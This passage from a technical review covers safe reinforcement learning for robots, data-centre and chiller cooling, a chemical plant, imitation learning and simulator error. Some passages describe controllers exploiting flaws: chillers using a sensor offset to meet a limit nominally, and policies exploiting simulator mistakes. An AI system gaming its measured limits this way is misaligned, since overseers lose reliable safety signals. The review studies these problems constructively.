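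Algorithms can also learn the boundary of the danger region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) presents one group of algorithms that store states from which the robot has already completed its task, and let it explore further as long as it can probably return to them. Another group estimates the probability of unsafe behaviour from past failures. This gives a much larger safe region but requires collecting examples of failure.

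Rescues can also distort learning. If the learner leans too far, the recovery policy saves the robot, and the run ends with a high reward, a standard algorithm credits the learner for the rescue and may reinforce the actions that came before it. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adjusting the learner's choices only at steps where the learner was in control, while still counting what happened in the rest of the run. It also trains the learner to copy the recovery policy, but only from successful rescues.

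The experiments compared SafeExplorer with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three simulated robots, with ten repeats each. The falls below are averages over a full training run.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if the recovery policy's own training counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
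| Ant (a four-legged body) | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 (a model of a commercial robot dog) | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column matters most to anyone who doesn't already have a recovery policy, because training one also involves falls. The policy could be trained in a simulator, but it would then inherit the simulator's errors. Even 830 falls would be a lot for a real Go1. Daneshmand and colleagues say that fewer falls in simulation don't guarantee safety in the real world.

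A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On a fourth simulated robot, Daneshmand and colleagues tried recovery policies that missed their quality threshold, and the robot fell about three times as often as with plain PPO. They recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before training anything on top of it. Limiting the expected number of falls without a recovery policy also did badly. On the Go1, one such method averaged 0.96 falls per episode against a limit of 0.05.

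More recent evidence from hardware comes from the race-car tests of SOOPER and its relatives, which limited only the average cost.

### Cooling data centres and office buildings

Learning controllers have had much longer trials in working plants, mostly in cooling, than on robots. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) let a controller learn on the server floor of a large Google data centre. It adjusted the fans and water valves of dozens of air-handling units, which blow cooled air towards the servers. If the air gets too warm, the servers slow down or suffer damage.

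The controller began by knowing nothing about how the floor would respond, and the team used no simulator. For three hours it changed each fan and valve at random, every 30 seconds, subject to

new setting = old setting + random step, cut off at the minimum and maximum

The minimum and maximum came from past operation, and a cap on the step size protected the hardware from sudden changes. The controller fitted a linear model of temperatures and air pressures to data from these three hours. It then used the model to make a new plan every 30 seconds, carrying out only the first step of each plan.

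This very simple filter checks settings, not temperatures. Each fan can be within its usual range while all of them together run slower than they ever have. That risk was acceptable on a server floor, where temperatures respond slowly. Lazic and colleagues describe no operator override or fallback controller.

They also tested whether the exploration was necessary. Cooling the floor cost about 7% more with a model trained on a week of ordinary operation than with the model trained on exploration data, even though the week provided 56 times as much data. With a model trained on three hours without deliberate exploration, it cost about 27% more. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of changing a setting. A very strict filter would cause the same problem by letting the learner only repeat normal operation. The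 new controller could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with the existing ones, but this estimate is based on days of operation, not months.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that a different AI system was directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand. The new system read thousands of sensors every five minutes. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' list of limits. The local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary rules. Google chose to give up some savings by keeping the system within a narrow range of conditions. It reported an improvement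 of 12% at launch and around 30% after nine months, compared with the period before AI control.

These are Google's own figures, and the announcement gives few technical details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the project as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing an RL controller at work. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, reduce this doubt by describing their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

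Their trials are also the best documented. An RL system controlled the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, for three months each. They had no accurate simulator of either plant. Every five minutes, the system generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the limits on actions. Ten neural networks, trained on the plant's own data, predicted the energy use and sensor readings that would follow each one. For a reading with an upper limit u, a combination stayed on the list only if

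μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction and σ is the networks' disagreement, as in SOOPER. Suppose that the limit on the water temperature is 45°F and σ is 0.6. A combination with a prediction of 44 passes, and one with 44.5 doesn't. From the remaining combinations the system usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of steps it tried a promising but uncertain one instead, so all its exploration took place inside the filter.

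The old controller, a set of hand-written rules, was always ready to take over. The learning system could act only after an operator flipped a switch. The old controller took over automatically if the learning system broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because its limits conflicted. Trane and the research team could also stop the learning system by hand.

The team switched between the old and new controllers every day and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The new controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Both controllers sometimes broke the sensor limits, at about the same rate. The survey describes this evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

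Past data was again a weakness, because the old rule-based controller had chosen the same settings so often that the first networks almost ignored the settings when predicting energy use. The networks lost little accuracy on the old data but were useless for choosing an action. The team wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction moved as experts expected. They eventually trained only on data from the learning system's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

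A filter depends on accurate sensors. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the main water pipe, but each chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The system learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which saved energy and still kept the reading in the main pipe at 45°F, within the limit. If the main sensor had instead been reading too low, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm without the filter detecting it.

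### A distillation column in Japan

The longest trial took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a chemical plant where ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators had to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the AI, reported that an RL controller ran this column for 35 days in early 2022 and that the products met their standards.

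The controller learned in a simulator that the companies built from the plant's design information, so it did not explore on the real column. The companies then checked its behaviour on live data and past records, including records of problems, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators spent six months reviewing the AI's suggestions and manually entering the ones they accepted before it controlled the valves directly.

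Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted what the AI could do. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks remained active. Interlocks physically or electronically block steps taken in a dangerous order. Operators could also stop the AI and return to ordinary control.

Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems, and that in its first year it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. All these reports come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. Still, a plant has little reason to keep a controller for four years if it regularly spoils the product. The trial is good evidence that a trained policy can run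 safely behind conventional protections. It is much weaker evidence about learning on the plant, because the AI had finished learning before it operated any valves.

### Exploring up to a pressure limit

In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) let an algorithm explore on the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric car. The algorithm searched for the most efficient setting of one temperature in the refrigerant circuit, while the pressure after the compressor had to stay below 21 bar.

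Here h is the pressure limit minus the measured pressure. The algorithm computes a second quantity from h that grows steeply as h approaches zero, and makes its steps towards the limit smaller in proportion. It starts from a setting known to be safe and first moves half a degree each way to learn which direction raises the pressure. It stops searching once the pressure comes within a set margin (1 bar in the study) of the limit.

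Garg and colleagues say that the method needs no prior model of the system. It needs a safe starting point, a known pressure limit, a way to measure or estimate the pressure, and a pressure that moves steadily in one direction as the setting changes. Someone also has to choose the constants that determine how quickly the steps shrink. If these constants are wrong, a single step can cross the limit, and the algorithm has no backup controller for that case.

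In a simulation, the best setting was very close to the limit. The algorithm stopped just short of the limit after 18 experiments, or an hour and a half. Two ordinary exploration methods took longer and broke the limit, though they had no information about where it was. On a real vehicle in a test chamber, the algorithm came within 2% of the best efficiency in two cases, with limits of 21 and 19 bar, and never broke either limit. But in both cases the best setting was at least about 7°C from the dangerous one, so these runs were an easy test of the barrier. The car-parts maker DENSO paid for the research.

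### Why slow plants are easier than people

A useful way to compare these machines is by the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, which is roughly the remaining margin divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. If a server room is 3°C below its limit and can warm by at most 0.2°C a minute, the operators have at least 15 minutes, enough for three decisions at Google's five-minute pace or for a person to walk over and flip the switch. If a robot's gripper is 2 centimetres from a finger and closing at half a metre per second, it will touch the finger in 0.04 seconds. No supervisor can react in that time, so the filter must already have the right model.

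Slow plants also rarely need a reset. When the learning system in a cooling plant does badly, the old controller takes over and the temperature drifts back to normal, so switching controllers both protects the plant and restores it for the next trial. Google's legged robot had to return to its starting position after each attempt, and it could walk back on its own unless it had fallen. A laundry robot can't restore a shirt it has torn, and it has no existing controller to take over the folding while engineers look for the fault.

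Plants can suffer irreversible harms, but many of these build up slowly. Large changes in speed can wear out a fan over months, so Lazic and colleagues limited the size of each change, although this doesn't limit the total change over many steps. Luo and colleagues didn't let their system choose the order in which the chillers take turns, because the effects on wear take weeks to appear. Some chemical processes are fast, however. Yokogawa notes that conventional advanced control copes badly with sudden vaporisation, and a process that can run away in seconds leaves no more time for a handover than a gripper does.

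Safe limits are also harder to set around people because the limits can depend on what those people do. A compressor's maker publishes a maximum pressure that stays the same whatever the controller does, but the distance at which a gripper becomes dangerous depends on what the child beside it does next. An engineer can avoid predicting the child by capping the gripper's speed and force so low that no contact could hurt anyone. However, the cap may leave the robot too weak to pull a wet sheet straight, and then it never collects the data it needs to learn how.

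## How far do human demonstrations take a robot, and what does practice add?

A laundry robot has no trusted controller to fall back on, but people know how to fold shirts. An operator can guide the robot's arms by remote control through a few hundred folds while a computer records the camera images and movements. A policy trained to copy these recordings doesn't have to start with random movements, which could knock over a nearby lamp.

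### How copying errors grow

Behaviour cloning treats copying as supervised learning, the method that also trains programs to label photographs. Each training example pairs a recorded situation s with the action a that the expert took. Training adjusts the policy π to reduce the average mismatch between π(s) and a. This needs no reward and no trials, so the training itself can't hurt anyone.

A robot's mistakes change what it has to deal with next, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph still gets an ordinary photograph next. If the robot grips a sleeve 2 centimetres too low, the shirt ends up crooked. The expert may never have produced a shirt like that, which would leave the policy with no examples of what to do with it and make another mistake more likely.

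Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the policy differs from the expert in a situation that the expert would encounter, and let each of the T steps cost between 0 and 1. If J now stands for the expected total cost, then

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The policy can make a mistake at any of T steps, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows up to 100 extra spoiled steps, which is all of them, so it gives no guarantee.

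The exact result for one bad case, in which the robot never recovers from its first mistake, is less extreme but still poor. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the robot has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing all 100 steps without one, and it spends about 37 steps off course on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be one step.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects expert advice about the situations that the learner itself gets into:

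1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy while the computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action he or she would have taken.
4. The program adds the labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

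J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error the best available policy would make on the situations from all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. If an expert can always straighten a crooked fold at a cost of 2, then u is 2. With the same ε and T as before, the main term is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, instead of 100.

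This improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If the robot tears the shirt, the expert can't repair it, so u can be as large as T and the bound goes back to T²ε. DAgger also lets half-trained policies act, so a real robot could do harm while gathering data. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no damage. In a later version called human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. This intervention protects the equipment and provides a new example.

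### When the classic bound is too pessimistic, and when it is not pessimistic enough

The T²ε bound combines two worst cases that often can't occur together. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on 1% of steps. If these disagreements are spread evenly, about 63% of 100-step demonstrations contain at least one, and a few demonstrations are enough to show that the policy is a poor copy. If they all fall in one run in a hundred, training may miss them, but the other 99 runs match the expert, so the average extra loss is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1.

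Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turn this kind of reasoning about whole runs into a theorem. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges a policy −log p when it gave probability p to the expert's action. With n demonstrations, the shortfall from the expert's performance is at most of order

R × log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies that the program can choose from. If the total reward can grow with the length of the task, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as in DAgger's best case. If the total is capped, for instance at 1 for a finished fold, the length makes no difference.

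This result requires that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation, that the available policies include one that matches the expert exactly, and that a single rule govern every step. If the program learns a separate rule for each step, there is T times as much to learn and the T² factor returns. It can also return when the expert's choices vary, as people's do. For example, an operator may sometimes fold the left sleeve first and sometimes the right. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

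Robots have a further problem because their actions are continuous. A program that copies chess moves can choose exactly the expert's move, but a robot that copies a joint angle will nearly always be slightly off. The effect depends on whether later steps shrink or enlarge the error. An error of 1 millimetre soon becomes negligible if each step multiplies it by 0.95, but reaches about 13 centimetres after 100 steps if each step multiplies it by 1.05.

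Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can grow exponentially even in a system that would settle by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two such systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose reactions steady that system but would unsettle the other. Both systems would be stable under a policy that did nothing, but that policy would copy the experts badly. A policy that copies the expert well has to react, and the demonstrations aren't enough to determine which reactions are right, so in one of the systems it makes small errors larger.

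This applies to any method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth policy with little or simple randomness. For systems that are unstable without constant correction, no method that learns only from watching the expert can always avoid it. However, the proof concerns specially constructed systems. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow this way. The theorem is a reason not to trust a policy merely because it closely matches the demonstrations, but it doesn't mean that most robots will fail.

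*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two habits of robot engineers. In one of them, action chunking, the policy plans a short sequence of movements and carries them out without using new observations. This can help because a slightly wrong policy can enlarge an error each time it reacts to it. During a chunk the policy doesn't react, so if the machine is stable, the error dies away. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller holds them at whatever position the policy requests. However, the policy can't respond if a hand gets in the way during a chunk, so something else has to stop the arm.

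For systems that are not stable by themselves, engineers can add small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this keeps the robot's errors from growing exponentially, without repeatedly going back to the expert with questions. On one simulated runner, it worked about as well as methods that do require this. Because the disturbances are small, they teach the robot to correct small deviations but not to recover from larger problems such as a dropped pan.

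### Learning from a record of good and bad actions

Behaviour cloning copies clumsy actions as readily as skilful ones. Offline RL can distinguish them because its fixed dataset includes rewards as well as actions. It can also outperform any single operator in the dataset. If one operator grasps well but folds slowly, and another grasps poorly but folds quickly, it can learn grasping from the first and folding from the second.

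An offline program, which learns only from recorded data, estimates the value of each possible action, and these estimates are unreliable for actions that nobody took. Suppose one recorded way of pulling a sleeve has a value of 60, and the program estimates this accurately. Twenty unrecorded ways each have a value of only 40, but the program's estimates for them contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 15. The chance that at least one of the twenty looks better than 60 is then about 85%. A robot that was still practising would try that action and correct the estimate, but an offline program keeps the error until someone runs the policy on a robot.

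Offline RL therefore has to be pessimistic about actions that are missing from the record. One way is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as SOOPER does. Another is to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data:

maximise E[total reward] − β × D(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the policy behind the record, D measures how far the new policy departs from it, and β sets the price of departing. For a standard choice of D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best new policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

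π_ref(a) × exp(A(a)/β)

The advantage A(a) is how much better action a is than π_ref's average result. If two actions are equally common in the record, with advantages of +1 and −1, then with β = 1 the new policy picks the better one 88% of the time. An action that never appears in the record has π_ref(a) = 0, so its probability stays at zero however high its estimated advantage.

This protects against untried actions but not against unfamiliar situations, where even a common action may be harmful. It also can't supply information that the record lacks. Skilled operators leave few examples of failure, just as the old cooling controllers left few examples of unusual settings. These gaps also make it hard to estimate a new policy's performance from old logs. Simchowitz and colleagues' result covers offline RL too, as long as the robot collects no new data.

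### Practice with a person ready to take over

Practice fills some of these gaps, and several groups have made it fast enough for real robots. *SERL* (2024) presents a software package for training robots through practice, with tools for computing rewards and resetting the scene. Robots using it learned to assemble a circuit board, route a cable and move objects in 25 to 50 minutes per policy on average.

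An extension called HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a person who watches throughout and steers the robot by remote control when it gets stuck or heads for a collision. The program stores these corrections with the robot's own attempts and learns from both. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses a similar procedure on five real tasks, some with deformable objects. It starts with 20 successful demonstrations of each task and continues with human corrections.

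The person works as a safety filter and a teacher at once, which is tiring and expensive. In July 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, presented AutoSERL, which replaces most of this work with rules based on a single demonstration. An engineer records one successful movement and marks two points on it. One is a safe place to retreat to, and the other is a point where the robot is in firm contact with its target. Three rules then guide the practice:

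- If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the demonstrated path, the program steers it back to within 5 millimetres, but never to a part of the path it has already passed.
- If the gripper makes less than 5 millimetres of progress in 20 steps near the target, the program treats it as stuck, moves it to the safe point and replays that part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of these corrections, the program switches them all off.

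Liu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with other methods on six tasks, with 50 test attempts for each. SERL and HIL-SERL started from 20 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning used 20 for the two insertion tasks, ten for the three hanging tasks and one for the drawer.

| Task | Behaviour cloning: successes | SERL: successes after the same time as AutoSERL | HIL-SERL: minutes to reach 50 out of 50 | AutoSERL: minutes to reach 50 out of 50 |
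|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 5 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Inserting a power plug | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 37 | 0 | 48 | 33 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 38 | 6 | 60 | 25 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 0 | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| Pulling open a drawer | 35 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The table is good evidence that guided practice adds a lot to copying. Unguided practice can be worse than copying for a while, since behaviour cloning beat SERL on four of the six tasks. However, the comparison ended as soon as AutoSERL had learned the task, and SERL might have caught up later.

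AutoSERL's policy can also outperform the demonstration it learned from. One clumsy demonstration of the power plug task took 99 steps, and the trained policy needed 54. The rules depend on each other, though. When Liu and colleagues removed only the rule for getting unstuck, the robot did worse than with plain SERL, because the first rule could steer it into positions where it was nearly stuck.

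In these comparisons, the objects started in the same place every time. In a separate test, in which the power plug was moved by up to 3 centimetres, AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL. A robot that succeeds 50 times out of 50 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The demonstrated path avoids only the obstacles that were there during the recording, so the robot could hit a new one, such as a cat that jumps onto the table. Liu and colleagues say that a single demonstration contains too little information for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

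### RECAP: learning from demonstrations, corrections and failures

Folding laundry is such a task. Physical Intelligence trained its π*0.6 model with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), a method that combines offline RL with human corrections and the robot's own practice. The company presented RECAP at a robotics conference in July 2026. π*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and produces movements. Its training begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.

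RECAP scores an attempt by its outcome and duration. Every step earns −1 except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large negative reward if it fails. A second network, the value function V, learns from the recorded attempts to predict the total reward still to come. If success is certain, V is roughly minus the number of remaining steps.

The program uses V to judge each short stretch of movement:

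A = rewards during the stretch + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the value function V predicts −300 before a stretch of 50 steps and −220 after. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = +30, so the robot is 30 steps further along than expected. If the robot crumples the shirt instead and V drops to −400, the advantage is −50 − 400 + 300 = −150. In one real folding attempt, the value function correctly marked the moment when the left arm swung up and crumpled the folded shirt.

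Next, the program turns each advantage into a label. If A is above a threshold chosen for the task, the policy network receives the words "Advantage: positive" along with the images and the instruction. Otherwise it receives "Advantage: negative". The network learns to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot works, the network always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in the data.

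A small calculation illustrates why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot straightened a sleeve by pulling from the left in 80% of past attempts and from the right in 20%. A quarter of the left pulls and three quarters of the right pulls earned a positive label. Among the positive examples, the share of right pulls is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%

The robot will now pull from the right more than twice as often, and the next round of practice starts from this new behavior. An action that never occurred in the data has no positive examples, so RECAP, like offline RL, tends to avoid it. Because bad attempts are labeled separately, the program can learn from them without imitating them.

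The data for a task come from demonstrations, the robot's unaided attempts, and attempts in which an operator steps in. RECAP always labels the operator's corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Physical Intelligence calls this a simplification, because operators don't always choose the best action and taking over in mid-movement is disruptive. In its experience, corrections help fix large mistakes but do little for finer qualities such as speed.

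In each round, the robot collects new attempts, and the program updates the value function with all the data so far, then trains the policy with fresh labels. Both networks start each round from their original pre-trained versions rather than the previous round's, because this prevented them from drifting. Each round of training took about 200 hours on average on one high-end H100 chip, in addition to the time on the robots.

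### What RECAP achieved

The tests used a two-armed robot. On the two hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. One task was folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts with a 500-second limit. The other was making a double espresso within 200 seconds without spilling the coffee or dropping the filter holder. Failure rates on both fell by about half. Final success rates were above 90% on every main task except varied laundry.

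For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections. The first round brought the success rate above 90%. The second mainly made the robots faster, and throughput rose by 50% overall. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 attempts with corrections per round. More practice data doesn't guarantee improvement at every stage, since throughput on this task dropped after the first round, then doubled after the second. By the end, the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes correctly within ten minutes.

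In another experiment, the engineers targeted one specific mistake. They laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. This suggests that practice can remove a known fault in fairly few attempts, at least when the fault is easy to reproduce and harmless. Engineers couldn't let a robot practice this way if the fault were pinching someone's finger, because it might repeat the fault hundreds of times.

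The company also trained a version on only demonstrations and corrections, without the unaided attempts. This version did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. Whether corrections or unaided practice helped more varied between tasks, but using both generally worked best. So a robot can learn things from its own successes and failures that it doesn't learn from a supervisor who steps in only at bad moments.

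RECAP still depends heavily on people, who judge the outcome of every attempt, make corrections and reset the scene. The robot finds new behaviour only through random variation in its policy and the operators' corrections. This keeps practice fairly tame, but the robot may never discover a better method that differs greatly from what people do. The company tested each policy where it had practised, although it also reports that a robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Sunday's robot did much worse in new places when it lacked general training data, which is a reason to want more tests in new places.

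Paid work can supply practice data too. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence and two partner companies, 2026) describes robots folding clothes in a San Francisco laundromat and packing orders in warehouses. These robots ran π0.6, the related model without RECAP's labels. One worked a full packing shift at 96.4% autonomy. Remote staff stepped in when it got into difficulty, and their interventions became training data for later versions. When the laundry company added its own data to the model's early training, interventions per load fell by half.

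### What this does for safety

Starting from demonstrations makes early practice much less dangerous, because the robot's movements stay close to those of careful demonstrators. This protection weakens as practice continues. RECAP's reward subtracts a point for every step, which encourages speed, and a faster arm hits harder. A CMDP would set separate limits on force and on closeness to people, but RECAP's training objective does not. A collision affects training only if it slows the robot down or leads a person to mark the attempt as a failure.

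Success rates hide the same distinction. Most failures in the box task came from running out of time, which harms nobody. A robot that failed on 3% of shirts by tearing them would have a higher success rate than one that failed on 10% by running out of time, but it would be worse to own. An attempt can also count as a success even if the robot knocked over a cup. Gao and colleagues therefore measure safety and task performance separately. They also warn that fewer human interventions aren't always an improvement, since withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

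The theory of imitation gives only a weak guarantee about harm. Suppose each job can include at most one accident. The policy can cause more accidents than the expert only if it departs from the expert's behaviour at some point, and the chance of that is at most Tε. To guarantee an extra risk below 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps, the policy would have to match the expert on all but one step in a million. Foster and colleagues' bound would require well over 10,000 demonstrations for a similar guarantee. Most departures are harmless, so the real risk may be far lower, but the demonstrations alone can't establish that.

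Demonstrations also seldom include recovery from serious mistakes, because skilled operators rarely make them. Corrections during practice help, but a good supervisor steps in before the situation becomes serious, so the robot learns to recover only from mild trouble. The supervisor must also notice the danger in time, which may not be possible if the gripper moves fast. Software agents that learn from recordings of people using computers may have a similar gap, since few employees would deliberately make a serious mistake, such as paying a fraudster, to demonstrate how to recover from it.

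Some researchers look for examples of danger in simulators instead. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) teaches a robot household tasks, such as loading an oven, from a single video of a person. Because a robot's body differs from a human's, the robot has to experiment with movements near those in the video. Before it moves, several networks trained on simulated examples estimate whether each candidate movement would cause a particular kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The robot carries out the movements with the lowest predicted risk. If none looks safe, it backs up and tries another way.

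These networks had already been trained on many simulated collisions and lost grips. Bahety and colleagues found that predicting danger needs a less accurate simulator than training a complete policy does. Their method also learned seven tasks more safely and efficiently than the alternatives they tried. But the robot can avoid only the kinds of danger that the simulator reproduces well enough for the networks to learn to predict.

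## What can be learned in a simulator known to be wrong?

A robot can crash repeatedly in a simulator without breaking anything. How much of what it learns there carries over to the real machine depends on how wrong the simulator is at each step, how long the task lasts, and whether training steers the policy towards situations the simulator gets wrong.

### How one-step errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma turns a simulator's error in a single step into a limit on its error over a whole task. Let ε be the largest total-variation distance between the simulated and the real next state, over all states and actions. Total variation measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If ε is 0.001, one can think of the simulator and reality as giving different results at most once in a thousand steps. If both use the same rewards, between 0 and R, then for any policy π

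|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

where J is the expected total reward, discounted as before by γ per step.

Suppose the policy runs in the simulator and the real system at once. After t steps, the chance that the two runs have separated is at most tε, and once they separate, the simulator can be wrong by up to R per step. Adding up the discounted errors, εR(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), gives the formula. The T²ε bound for behaviour cloning arises for the same reason, because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

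With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the largest possible total is 100. The bound allows an error of 9.9 when ε is 0.001 and 99 when ε is 0.01. At 0.01 the bound is useless, because a policy with a nearly perfect score in the simulator could score close to zero in reality.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this reasoning overstates the risk, because tε eventually exceeds 1 and no probability can. The chance of separation is really at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which leads to a smaller limit:

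R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For the two cases above, this gives 9.0 and 49.7. They also prove that no smaller limit always holds. In laundry terms, their worst case is a simulated robot that holds a shirt forever and earns 1 per step, while the real robot has a chance ε of dropping it at each step and can never pick it up again.

Actual errors are often much smaller than the bound. Most tasks allow some recovery, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. ε is also the error at the worst state and action, which the policy may rarely meet. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. If the error is 0.1 whenever the gripper touches cloth and zero otherwise, and the gripper touches cloth in 1% of steps, the average error is only 0.001.

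### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The lemma takes one policy as given, but training searches through many policies for the one with the highest simulated reward. Suppose a simulator is right about 999 ways of gripping a hem, the best of which works 95% of the time, and wrong about one more, which always works in simulation and never in reality. A robot that picked grips at random would choose the bad one once in a thousand tries on average, but a robot trained to maximise simulated reward would choose it every time.

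Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in their review, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that policies can do very well in simulation simply by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies, and that running these policies on a real robot can endanger people nearby. In the garment tests described earlier, the grippers in one simulator passed through the cloth. A policy trained there could learn to reach the back of a shirt by going through the front.

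*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the lemma for simulators learned from data, with an added term for how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Training increases that distance, so a simulator that was accurate for the old policy may be poor for the new one. Lobel and Parr add that the simulator's best policy can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice their limit, because the simulator may overrate its own best policy and underrate the real one.

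### Fitting the simulator to the real machine

The right remedy depends on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues distinguish a simulator with the wrong parameters, such as too little friction, from one that lacks a mechanism. They also warn that a simulator can use the wrong measure of success. It may count a plug as inserted once it is deep enough, even if the plug would fall out of a real socket. More accurate physics doesn't correct that error, so engineers have to check simulated successes against real outcomes.

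For wrong parameters, the usual remedy is system identification. Engineers record the real robot carrying out some movements, replay the same commands in the simulator, and adjust the parameters ξ to

minimise the sum of |real state − simulated state under ξ|²

They can fit delays and motor behaviour the same way as friction and mass, and repeat the fit with data from each new policy.

Fitting a simulator's parameters to recordings of the real system can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Suppose a real drawer sticks halfway, but the simulated drawer has the same friction everywhere. The best fit is a compromise that makes the simulated drawer too stiff at first and too loose at the sticking point. For such cases, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a learned residual model. A neural network learns the difference between the simulator's predictions and the recordings, and the simulator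 adds this correction at every step. The network can learn where the drawer sticks if the recordings include it sticking. Researchers have used such corrections for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones and for a soft, air-driven robot arm.

### Training in many simulators at once

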